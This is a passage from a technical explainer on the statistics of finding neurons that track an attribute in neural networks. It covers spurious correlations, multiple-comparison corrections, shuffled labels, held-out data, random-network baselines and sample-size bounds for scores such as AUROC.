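highest correlation = *t* / √(*n* − 2 + *t*²)

For 348,160 neurons and 100 inputs, *t* is 4.89 and the highest correlation is 4.89 / √(98 + 23.9) = 0.44. The highest correlation is 0.84 with 20 inputs, 0.15 with 1,000, and 0.05 with 10,000. The number of neurons matters much less than the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, a model with ten times as many neurons would raise the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.48.

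The recipe assumes normally distributed activations. When the attribute is rare, neurons that are active on only a few inputs can reach higher correlations by chance than it predicts. If one of 100 inputs has the attribute and a neuron is active on only one input, there is a 1 in 100 chance that they are the same input, which would give a correlation of 1.0.

A search on a small sample can also miss neurons that are related to the attribute. Suppose one neuron has a true correlation of 0.30 with the attribute. With 100 inputs, about 420 unrelated neurons would score above 0.30, so the related neuron would probably rank far down the list. With 1,000 inputs, practically no unrelated neuron would score that high.

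Statisticians call such chance matches spurious correlations. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) demonstrates them in simulated data, where the highest correlation over 60 samples rises as the number of variables grows from 800 to 6,400. A probe that combines several neurons can match an attribute by chance even more closely than a single neuron can. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) derived the distribution of the best correlation that any combination of *s* variables can reach by chance. For *N* independent variables and a large number of samples *n*, its square is roughly the sum of the *s* largest of *N* squared standard normal values, divided by *n*. By this formula, the best combination of ten unrelated neurons out of 348,160 would reach a correlation of about 0.14 with 10,000 inputs, compared with 0.05 for the best single neuron.

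Fan and colleagues also simulated 1,000 variables, first all independent, then with 500 of them correlated with each other at 0.8. The correlation made little difference to the highest scores that arose by chance, so the figures for independent neurons are a reasonable guide to a real network.

### Correcting for the number of neurons

The simplest remedy is to demand stronger evidence when testing more neurons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The probability of at least one false match is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), so the correction works whether or not the neurons are independent. *Truth Neurons* (2025), a search for neurons that support truthful answers, applies this correction to a *t*-test for each neuron.

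With a Bonferroni correction for 348,160 neurons, the significance threshold is 0.05 / 348,160 = 0.00000014. A neuron that perfectly separates 10 inputs from 10 others has a *p*-value (the probability of doing at least that well by luck) of 1/184,756, or 0.0000054, so no neuron could pass with that sample. With groups of equal size, even a perfect neuron needs at least 13 inputs in each to pass. The correlation needed to pass is about 0.49 with 100 inputs, 0.16 with 1,000 and 0.05 with 10,000. A neuron with a true correlation of 0.30 would pass only once or twice in 100 samples of 100 inputs. The correction therefore protects against false matches but misses real ones unless the researcher collects more inputs. With 10,000 inputs, however, a neuron can pass with a correlation too weak to be useful.

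*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) applies the correction to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It uses hospital emergency records to look for neurons that respond to a single type of diagnosis. One of its scores, surprisal, depends only on a neuron's rank, so the top-ranked neuron for a diagnosis gets the maximum score even if its link to the diagnosis is weak.

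For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron and diagnosis with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity (how far the neuron favours that diagnosis over the others). After correction for all pairs of neurons and diagnoses, two of the four were significant. One of the other two had the maximum surprisal but a corrected *p*-value of 1.00. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that ranking reduces statistical power. The top neuron out of *N* can never have a *p*-value below 1/*N* on rank alone, so in practice only selectivity could make a pair significant.

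A researcher who can tolerate a few false matches can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among the selected neurons. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *p*-values from lowest to highest and compares the *k*-th with a limit of *k* times the target rate, divided by the number of tests. It selects every neuron up to the last one whose *p*-value is below its limit.

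Correcting for multiple tests changes little when there are few tests and many real effects. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) tests neuron sets for 72 labels, such as "English", against random sets of the same size. Before correction, 43 sets were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and 42 remained significant after correction.

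Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to control the false discovery rate. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. It then trains a classifier on the features and copies together. If a feature is useless, its copy is equally likely to get the larger weight. The number of copies that outweigh their features by a given margin therefore estimates how many useless features outweigh their copies by that margin.

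With 4,096 sentences from film reviews, the method kept 129 of 512 features for positive or negative sentiment at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them would be false on average. The method needs more inputs than features, so Enkhbayar first cut 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activation, which may have removed rare but informative ones. The guarantee on the false discovery rate also depends on how well a normal distribution describes the activations, but most sparse autoencoder features are 0 on most inputs. Enkhbayar measured the classifier's 77.4% accuracy on the training sentences, so it doesn't resolve these doubts.

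### Shuffled labels

Instead of calculating how far luck can go, a researcher can measure it. Shuffling the labels among the inputs breaks any link between the attribute and the activations, but leaves the activations and the correlations between neurons as they were. The researcher repeats the whole search on the shuffled labels, notes the best score, and does this *B* times:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a best score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

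*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in the field, recommends this formula for comparisons with shuffled labels and other kinds of randomised analysis. With *B* shuffles, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

If the neurons were independent, about 85% of label shuffles with 10 inputs per group would produce a perfect neuron, so a perfect score on the real labels would have a *p*-value of about 0.85. When neurons are strongly correlated, shuffling is less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for near-identical neurons succeeding or failing together.

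Shuffling the labels requires no new inputs because the researcher can reuse the recorded activations. Each shuffle requires scoring the neurons again, which takes little compute for a correlation but more for a probe, because the researcher has to retrain it. If a label belongs to a whole prompt, all the prompt's tokens have to share one label during shuffling. Otherwise the test treats the tokens as independent and underestimates how well a neuron can score by chance.

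Shuffling also does not rule out neurons that respond to a misleading attribute. In the X-ray example, a neuron that responds to one hospital's markings would pass the test if most of the pneumonia images came from that hospital, because the neuron's match with the labels is not due to chance.

### Held-out inputs

A third remedy is to select neurons on one part of the data and test them on the rest. Suppose a researcher has 20 inputs with the attribute and 20 without, and uses half of each group for selection. About 262 unrelated neurons will have an AUROC of at least 0.9 on that half. Each has a 1 in 1,329 chance of doing so again on the held-out half, so on average only 0.2 of them will. Any correction for multiple comparisons on the held-out half needs to cover only the selected neurons, not the whole model.

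A held-out score also removes the inflation, because the held-out inputs played no part in choosing the neuron. Cavus and colleagues tested their probes for wrong answers this way and got an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. The first two are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the last is weak.

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for selection, which raises the risk of missing real neurons. The split also works only if the two parts are independent. Tokens from a prompt that the researcher used for selection are not held out, and neither are paraphrases of that prompt or inputs the researcher looked at before changing the selection. A held-out set from the same source can have the same flaws as the selection set, so the hospital neuron would pass this test too.

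### A network that had learned nothing

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis tested many small regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

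The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT network that has random weights and so has learned nothing. The network was run on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Its activations were averaged over each sentence, and each layer was reduced to its principal components, the weighted sums of neurons that capture most of the variation. Each component was then correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. At the usual 5% level, without correction for multiple tests, some components appeared to track sentiment. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to pass, and about one unrelated component in 20 will reach it. A simple probe trained on the random network's layers also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

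The authors deliberately left out the correction and call this the easy case because they don't expect the individual correlations to survive it. They warn that in harder cases the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

In a further test, they trained probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences, using the real BERT and 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although its lead grew in the later layers. When they repeated the test with parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't help here, and more inputs would only make the result more certain, because the correlations are real. A random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern of activations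 each time, so information in the words survives the random layers.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of different sizes and on versions of these models with random weights. A language model described each feature, and they scored each description by how well a language model could use it to tell where the feature was active.

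In the larger models, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token got fresh random noise as its input. However, features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

A random network is a useful comparison for any claim that a model has learned to track an attribute. Held-out inputs are enough if the claim is only that a neuron can detect the attribute. Comparing against random networks requires one more run over the inputs for each random copy, plus a new search or probe.

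### Judging a neuron by its top examples

Researchers often describe a neuron by what the inputs that activate it most have in common. This also relies on a small sample, even if the dataset is huge. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), earlier work suggests that using more than 5 to 10 top examples adds little to a description, and one current method uses 15 drawn from the top 1,000.

Suppose 30% of inputs have some attribute. The five inputs that most activate an unrelated neuron will all have it with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so among 348,160 such neurons, about 850 would match by chance. With ten top inputs, the number falls to about two. Chance matches are much less likely for a rare attribute, but someone who writes a description after seeing the examples can choose any property they happen to share. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that top examples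 show only correlation, not what causes the neuron to activate, and they can change with the dataset.

Top examples also provide no information about the inputs that don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Every picture that activates it shows an animal, so raters who see only those pictures would give "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". The IoU, which uses all the pictures, is 1.0 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". (The score from top examples is precision as defined above, and recall in the terminology of Oikarinen and colleagues.)

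A sanity check that doubled the number of labels for an attribute by adding random ones confirmed the problem. The score based only on active inputs fell for no neurons, while the correlation over the full dataset fell for 99.9% of them.

They also tested a common compromise, which computes the correlation from 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. This correlation fell for only 60% of neurons, because 25 random inputs are too few to include the wrong labels when the attribute is rare. If the added labels cover a share *g* of all inputs, the chance that the random inputs contain at least one is 1 − (1 − *g*)²⁵. The table compares this formula with the results of Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations of ideal neurons.

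| Share of inputs with the attribute | Chance that 25 random inputs include a wrong label | Simulations in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

They measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using neurons whose function was already known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation over the full dataset scored 0.88 and correlation over the 50 chosen inputs scored 0.66. Most of these neurons came from the networks' final layers, so the gap may differ elsewhere. The researchers concluded that neither scoring on top inputs only nor scoring on a mixture of top and random inputs is reliable alone, and they criticised earlier evaluations for very small samples. They also advise testing a description on different data from those used to write it.

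In a second study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that labelling a full dataset by hand would cost about $600 for one neuron and one description, with three raters per image. To reduce this cost, they mostly showed raters the images that matter for the correlation, chosen using the neuron's activation and a cheap model's prediction of whether the attribute was present. They then gave less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen, which removes the bias of top-only scoring. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same error.

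Their raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 have the attribute, raters would wrongly label about 129 images as having it and correctly label only about 9. Combining several ratings of the same image with Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the attribute is, cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

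## How the number of inputs limits the error of a score

When the sample is small, unrelated neurons can score well by chance, and the scores of neurons that do track the attribute can be distorted. A neuron's true score is the one it would get over the whole source of inputs, and its measured score is the one it gets on the probing dataset. Yan and colleagues worked out how many inputs are needed to keep these two scores close for all the candidates in a search at once.

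### The error of one score

Accuracy is the easiest case. On each input the neuron and the attribute either agree or disagree, so accuracy is an average of ones and zeros. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values in a fixed range, limits how often such an average strays from its true value. For *n* inputs and any error ε:

probability that measured and true accuracy differ by ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2*n*ε²)

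Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable failure probability δ, and solving for ε, gives the error that the score will stay within with probability 1 − δ:

error = √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

Neuron A had an accuracy of 0.90 on the ten sentences. If those sentences were a random draw from some source of text, the error at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) would be 0.43, so the neuron's true accuracy could be as low as 0.47. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 738 inputs. Halving it to 0.025 takes four times as many, because the error shrinks with the square root of *n*.

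### The error across all candidates

A researcher who measures 1,000 scores at 95% confidence should expect up to 50 of them to be further off than the formula allows, and the highest score is especially likely to be one of these. The theorem of Yan and colleagues deals with this by dividing the failure probability among the candidates. Write *r*(δ) for the error that a single score exceeds with probability at most δ. If the inputs are independent draws from the source, and the list of *N* candidates is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

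for every candidate, |measured score − true score| ≤ *r*(δ/*N*)

By the definition of *r*, any given candidate's error exceeds *r*(δ/*N*) with probability at most δ/*N*. By the union bound, at least one of the *N* candidates' errors exceeds *r*(δ/*N*) with probability at most *N* × δ/*N* = δ. As with the Bonferroni correction, the candidates need not be independent.

For accuracy, the error becomes √(ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*)). With 1,000 candidates, an error of 0.05 takes 2,120 inputs, compared with 738 for a single candidate.

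A corollary concerns the candidate that the search selects, which is the one with the highest measured score. Its true score can't be far below that of the candidate that is really best:

true score of the selected ≥ its measured score − *r*

≥ measured score of the best − *r*

≥ true score of the best − 2*r*

The middle step holds because the selected candidate has the highest measured score. With *r* = 0.05, candidates with true scores of 0.80 and 0.90 could both measure 0.85, and the search could select the worse one. To guarantee that the selected candidate is within 0.05 of the best, *r* has to be 0.025, which takes four times as many inputs. The corollary compares candidates only with one another, so if every attribute on the list describes the neuron poorly, the search will still return one of them, with a true score within 2*r* of the best on the list.

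Researchers can use the same reasoning to test the result of a search. If the top candidate's measured score is more than 2*r* above the runner-up's, it has the highest true score with probability 1 − δ.

### Which inputs count

Recall uses only the inputs that have the attribute. Yan and colleagues treat it as an accuracy calculated after throwing away all the other inputs, so the formula for accuracy applies with a smaller sample. Precision is likewise an accuracy on the inputs that make the neuron fire, and IoU an accuracy on the inputs that do at least one of the two. All of these errors, and that of AUROC, fit one formula with an effective sample size *n*ₑ:

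error = √(ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*ₑ))

| Score | Effective sample size *n*ₑ | *n*ₑ for neuron A | Error for neuron A, one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all inputs | 10 | 0.43 |
| Recall | inputs with the attribute | 4 | 0.68 |
| Precision | inputs on which the neuron fires | 3 | 0.78 |
| IoU | inputs with the attribute, or on which it fires, or both | 4 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | base rate × (1 − base rate) × all inputs | 2.4 | 0.88 |

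The paper's list of formulas defines the quantities for recall, precision and IoU as shares of the dataset, but its derivation uses counts, and only counts give sensible errors. Yan and colleagues suggest that researchers collect inputs until the effective sample is as large as they need.

The error differs between candidates when their effective samples differ. In a search for the neuron that best matches one attribute, every neuron has the same effective sample for recall, but a neuron that fires on three inputs out of 10,000 has an effective sample of only three for precision. It can easily get a perfect precision of 1.0, yet at 99.9% confidence the formula gives an error larger than 1, even before any correction for the number of neurons. In a search for the attribute that best matches one neuron, rare attributes have the noisiest AUROCs, so they can more easily get the top score by chance.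 With 50,000 inputs and 1,000 candidates, the error is 0.03 for an attribute with a base rate of 10% and 0.33 for one with a base rate of 0.1%. When errors differ between candidates, the 2*r* in the corollary becomes the sum of the selected candidate's error and the best candidate's error.

### How many inputs AUROC needs

The formula for AUROC comes from Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to AUROC, because AUROC is an average over pairs of inputs and each input belongs to many pairs. They used McDiarmid's inequality instead, which works for any quantity that changes only a little when one input changes. Suppose *n*₁ inputs have the attribute and *n*₀ do not. Swapping one input with the attribute for another affects only the pairs that contain it, which are 1/*n*₁ of the total, so AUROC moves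 by at most 1/*n*₁. Swapping one without the attribute moves it by at most 1/*n*₀. McDiarmid's inequality combines these limits:

probability of an error of ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε² / (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀))

The fraction 1/(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀) equals ρ(1 − ρ)*n*, where ρ is the base rate, and this is the effective sample size in the table. With *N* candidates, the number of inputs that guarantees an error of at most ε is:

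*n* = ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)ε²)

For 1,000 candidate attributes, 95% confidence and an error of 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000) = 10.6. At a base rate of one half, *n* = 10.6 / (2 × 0.25 × 0.0025), or about 8,500 inputs. The same formula applies to searching 348,160 neurons for the best one for a single attribute. Agarwal and colleagues proved that version directly, for a choice from any finite list of ranking functions.

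| Base rate | One candidate | 1,000 candidates | 348,160 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 8,500 | 13,200 |
| 10% | 8,200 | 23,500 | 36,600 |
| 1% | 75,000 | 214,000 | 332,000 |
| 0.1% | 739,000 | 2.1 million | 3.3 million |

Multiplying the number of candidates by 348 raises the number of inputs needed by only 55%. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as inputs are added, so a fixed number of extra inputs makes a large error ten times less likely for each candidate, which offsets having ten times as many candidates. At a base rate of one half, this takes about 1,840 extra inputs. Scoring every pair of 1,000 attributes and 348,160 neurons would take about 18,700 inputs.

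A low base rate increases the number of inputs needed far more, because the error of AUROC depends on how many inputs have the attribute. For 1,000 candidates, the formula requires 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀ to be at most 1/2,119. At least 2,120 inputs must therefore have the attribute, however many lack it, and finding that many at a base rate of 0.1% takes over two million random inputs. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, since all its inputs count. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, for the same guarantee, AUROC needs 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)) times as many inputs as accuracy at a base rate of ρ, or 4 times as many at one half and 101 times as many at 1%.

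### What balancing the dataset changes

The researcher can avoid most of this sampling by deliberately collecting inputs with the attribute. About 4,240 inputs with the attribute and 4,240 without it give an error of 0.05 for 1,000 candidates. At a base rate of 1%, random sampling would take 25 times as many. The bound still applies because Agarwal and colleagues proved it for any fixed mix of the two kinds of input, as long as the inputs of each kind are drawn independently.

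A balanced dataset works well for finding the neuron that matches a given attribute, because the same dataset can be used for all 348,160 neurons. It works less well for finding the attribute that matches a given neuron, because a dataset balanced for "French" will not be balanced for "question". That search needs either a separate balanced dataset for each attribute or enough inputs to cover the rarest attribute.

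It can also change what a score measures. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of inputs with the attribute and on 1% of inputs without it:

| Base rate in the dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.989 | 0.945 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

AUROC and recall are the same in every row, because neither depends on how common the attribute is. Precision and IoU fall steeply, so a neuron that looks nearly perfect on balanced data may be wrong on most of the occasions when it fires on ordinary text. The researcher can convert precision to the real base rate:

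precision = recall × ρ / (recall × ρ + false alarm rate × (1 − ρ))

The false alarm rate is the share of inputs without the attribute on which the neuron fires. Converting to precision at a base rate of 1% magnifies any error in this rate. With 4,240 inputs without the attribute, a researcher can measure a false alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.3 percentage points, so the precision could be anywhere between 0.41 and 0.56. Inputs without the attribute are usually easy to collect, so it makes sense to include many more of them than a balanced set would have.

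### What the simulations showed

To check the formulas, Yan and colleagues generated artificial data with known true scores. In one setting, the attribute was present on 5% of inputs, the neuron fired on 5%, and both happened on 3%. In the other, the attribute was present on only 0.1% of inputs, and the neuron still fired on 5%, including 90% of the inputs with the attribute. For each dataset size, they drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the error that 95% of them stayed within.

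Accuracy had the smallest error in both settings. For the common attribute, AUROC had the next smallest, and IoU, recall and precision had larger errors that were similar to each other. For the rare attribute, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU.

Calculations for 10,000 inputs help explain this order. In the table, "limit" is the error that the formulas above give for a single candidate. "Usual" is the error that 95% of datasets would stay within, estimated from each score's variance.

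| Score | Common: true value | Common: limit | Common: usual | Rare: true value | Rare: limit | Rare: usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.061 | 0.012 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.061 | 0.012 |

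In the rare setting, only about 10 of the 10,000 inputs have the attribute, while about 500 make the neuron fire. Recall depends on the 10 and precision on the 500. AUROC has a smaller error than recall because, for a neuron that either fires or stays silent, it is the average of recall and the share of inputs without the attribute on which the neuron is silent. That share has very little error, so the error of AUROC is about half that of recall.

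Precision and IoU look reliable for the rare attribute because their absolute error is tiny, but their true values are only 0.018, so the relative error is large. On average, about 9 of the 500 inputs that make the neuron fire have the attribute, and the number in a given sample will usually be between 4 and 15. The measured precision can therefore be less than half the true value or more than one and a half times as high. A researcher comparing neurons on precision would have trouble telling this neuron from one with a precision of 0.01 or 0.03.

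The small error of accuracy is little help either, because at 0.95 this neuron still scores lower than one that never fires (0.999).

Yan and colleagues tested the corollary in a second simulation. They gave one artificial neuron 1,000 candidate attributes with base rates between 0.01% and 10%, selected the attribute with the highest measured score, and recorded how far its true score fell below the best true score. Over 1,000 repetitions, this shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* for every score. Accuracy had the smallest shortfall, followed by AUROC. The result supports the predicted rate, but the artificial inputs were independent by construction, so the simulation couldn't test the assumption of independence.

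The theorem also requires scores between 0 and 1, according to Yan and colleagues' project page. They had no simple formula for the errors of correlation, the difference of means and some other scores that use raw activations, so they measured those errors by simulation. In data where 0.2% of inputs had the attribute, these errors also shrank roughly as 1/√*n*.

### When tokens are not independent

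The theorem assumes independent inputs, but tokens from the same prompt are not independent. The formula for effective sample size therefore divides the number of tokens by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For the 100 prompts of 200 tokens with an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so their 20,000 tokens are equivalent to 957 independent ones.

Someone who scores 1,000 candidates by accuracy on those prompts could calculate three different errors:

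| What counts as an observation | Sample size | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 20,000 | 0.016 |
| Tokens after dividing by the design effect | 957 | 0.074 |
| Every prompt | 100 | 0.23 |

The first is wrong because it ignores the clustering. The second is the best estimate, but not a guarantee. The design effect describes how much clustering inflates the variance of an average, whereas Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of large errors, so combining them doesn't necessarily give a valid bound. The third is a guarantee if the prompts are independent and equally long. The accuracy within each prompt is between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the 100 prompts whatever the ICC.

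The design effect can help decide how many prompts to label and how many tokens to use from each. With an ICC of 0.1, the 8,500 independent inputs needed for AUROC at a base rate of one half correspond to about 8,500 prompts with one token each, 1,600 prompts with ten tokens, or 890 prompts with 200 tokens. Even with much longer prompts, at least about 850 would be needed.

That limit assumes that any two tokens in a prompt are equally correlated, however far apart they are. If the correlation is instead 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart, and so on, a prompt of 200 tokens is equivalent to about 11 independent tokens, close to the 9.6 given by a constant ICC of 0.1. But a prompt of 2,000 tokens is equivalent to about 106, compared with 10 under the constant ICC. Collecting longer prompts therefore helps much only if the correlation fades with distance.

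Real activations seem to have both kinds of correlation, because Cagnetta and Acevedo found a component common to the whole sequence on top of one that fades with distance. They also measured how many tokens in a row a sparse autoencoder feature stays active. In all five models, these runs tended to get longer with depth, then level off or shrink slightly in the last quarter of the network. Most of this growth disappeared when they shuffled the tokens, so it isn't just a result of some features being active more often. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal from single features fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. These results are about individual features, so they are better evidence about single neurons than correlations for whole layers are.

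Lubana and colleagues found that the correlation also differs noticeably between positions in a text, so an ICC measured on the first 200 tokens of each document may not hold for the next 200.

The most cautious approach is to estimate the variation between prompts directly from the data. Clustered standard errors do this by allowing results within a group to be related. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested such methods on simulated, grouped benchmark questions and concluded that intervals of this type can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 100 prompts, researchers should treat any margin of error for a neuron's score as approximate.

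### When the list of candidates is not finite

The union bound requires a list of candidates that the researcher fixed before looking at the data. If the researcher tries 100 firing thresholds for each neuron and keeps the best one, the list becomes 100 times longer. When the score is accuracy, covering the longer list takes about 920 more inputs at an error of 0.05.

Scoring combinations of neurons takes more inputs. There are about 10⁴⁹ ways to choose ten neurons out of 348,160. If the researcher scores each set by adding up the ten activations, the theorem still applies, but AUROC on balanced data needs about 93,000 inputs instead of 13,200. The theorem doesn't apply to a probe that learns its own weights, because the probe has infinitely many possible settings.

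Learning theorists handle infinite lists by counting only candidates that behave differently on the sample. *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2005) replaces the number of candidates with the number of distinct ways they can rank inputs with the attribute against inputs without it. The guarantee then covers infinite lists, but the exponent in the bound is 16 times smaller, so a researcher would need roughly 16 times as many inputs even if the count were the same.

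Bounds of this type can require more samples than anyone would use in practice. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) analyses simple linear formulas that approximate how a model behaves around one input. With 100 features, a limit of 5 on the size of the explanation and an error of 0.1, its bound requires about 2.9 million samples. The paper describes the constants as "quite conservative". The number of features again enters only through a logarithm, so other terms in the bound account for most of the sample count.

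### How much the worst case overstates the need

Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities hold for any distribution of activations, including the least favourable. Most neurons are easier to measure than that.

For AUROC, Agarwal and colleagues compared their bound with the actual variance. If the true AUROC is *A*, the variance is at most *A*(1 − *A*) divided by the number of inputs in the smaller group, and at best *A*(1 − *A*)/(*n*₁*n*₀), which is far smaller. With a normal approximation and the largest possible variance, testing 1,000 candidates at a base rate of one half takes about 3,300 inputs for an error of 0.05, instead of 8,500. For a candidate with an AUROC of 0.9, about 1,200 would be enough. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the normal approximation is valid only for large samples, and recommend McDiarmid's bound as safer for small ones.

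The gap between the bound and the usual error is largest when a neuron is nearly perfect. Suppose 50 of 50,000 inputs have the attribute and the neuron's true AUROC is 0.99. The bound for a single candidate allows an error of 0.19, but the largest possible variance gives a usual error of only 0.03. Yan and colleagues also matched each final-layer neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the class it predicts. AUROC improved much faster with more inputs than it had in the artificial data. They suggest that these neurons are unusually good at separating their class from the others. If so, *A*(1 − *A*) is small, which may explain the faster improvement.

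Accuracy is an even more extreme example. If 0.1% of inputs have an attribute, a neuron that matches it perfectly has an accuracy of 1.0 and a neuron that never fires has 0.999. To guarantee that the perfect neuron scores higher, *r* has to be below 0.0005, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 8.8 million inputs. But the perfect neuron scores higher as soon as the sample includes one input with the attribute, and 3,000 random inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one.

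The union bound contributes much less to the excess. Yan and colleagues point out that their theorem does not account for relations between candidates and could be tightened for particular lists of them. But if half of the 348,160 neurons were exact copies of the other half, removing the copies would lower the requirement for AUROC only from 13,200 inputs to 12,600.

The size of the best candidate's lead matters more. In the theory behind their bootstrap method for measuring stability, Yan and colleagues assume that the best candidate's true score exceeds every other by at least Δ. The search then finds that candidate with probability 1 − δ if *r*(δ/*N*) is at most Δ/2. For AUROC, balanced data and 348,160 neurons, the search needs 13,200 inputs when the lead is 0.1, about 1,500 when it is 0.3, and about 329,000 when it is 0.02. Since nobody knows the lead in advance, a researcher can start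 with a small balanced sample and collect more only if the top neurons have close scores.

With 20 inputs that have the attribute and 20 that don't, the theorem allows an error of 0.91 for 348,160 neurons, which is too large to guarantee anything. But the chance that at least one unrelated neuron separates the two groups perfectly is about three in a million. Forty independent inputs can therefore show that a neuron is related to the attribute, but not that it is the best neuron for it, because several neurons with true AUROCs of 0.95 or more could also get a perfect score on so few inputs.

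## How many inputs were enough in published tests

The error formulas describe the worst case, so they don't show how many inputs a particular search needs. Some studies have estimated this by repeating the search on samples of increasing size and looking for the point where the result stops changing. The sizes they settled on range from 50 speech clips to 10 million tokens.

### Finding the same neurons with fewer problems

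Wang and colleagues ran this test on RACE, their method for ranking neurons by how reliably each contributes to a module's output. They scored the neurons of Qwen3-4B on 10, 50, 100, 200 and 300 of the 378 MBPP+ programming problems, with each subset containing the smaller ones. They compared the neurons selected from each subset with those selected from all 378 problems, using the Jaccard index averaged over layers. The token counts in the table assume about 260 tokens per answer, the average length.

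| Problems | Tokens | MLP, top 1% | MLP, top 10% | Attention, top 1% | Attention, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,600 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 13,000 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 26,000 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 52,000 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 78,000 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The top 1% of MLP neurons is 97 per layer. About 71 of the 97 neurons selected using 10 problems were also selected using the full set, and this rose to about 87 with 100 problems. The number of problems affected the selection far more than RACE's settings did. When Wang and colleagues varied the prior over several orders of magnitude, the top 1% kept a Jaccard index of at least 0.98.

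The figures in the table overstate how well two independent studies would agree, because the full set contains every subset. The 300-problem subset makes up 79% of the full set of 378. Even if the scores were pure noise, the top 1% of neurons from the 300 problems would share about half its neurons with the top 1% from all 378, for a Jaccard index of about 0.35. Two unrelated selections of that size would have an index of about 0.005.

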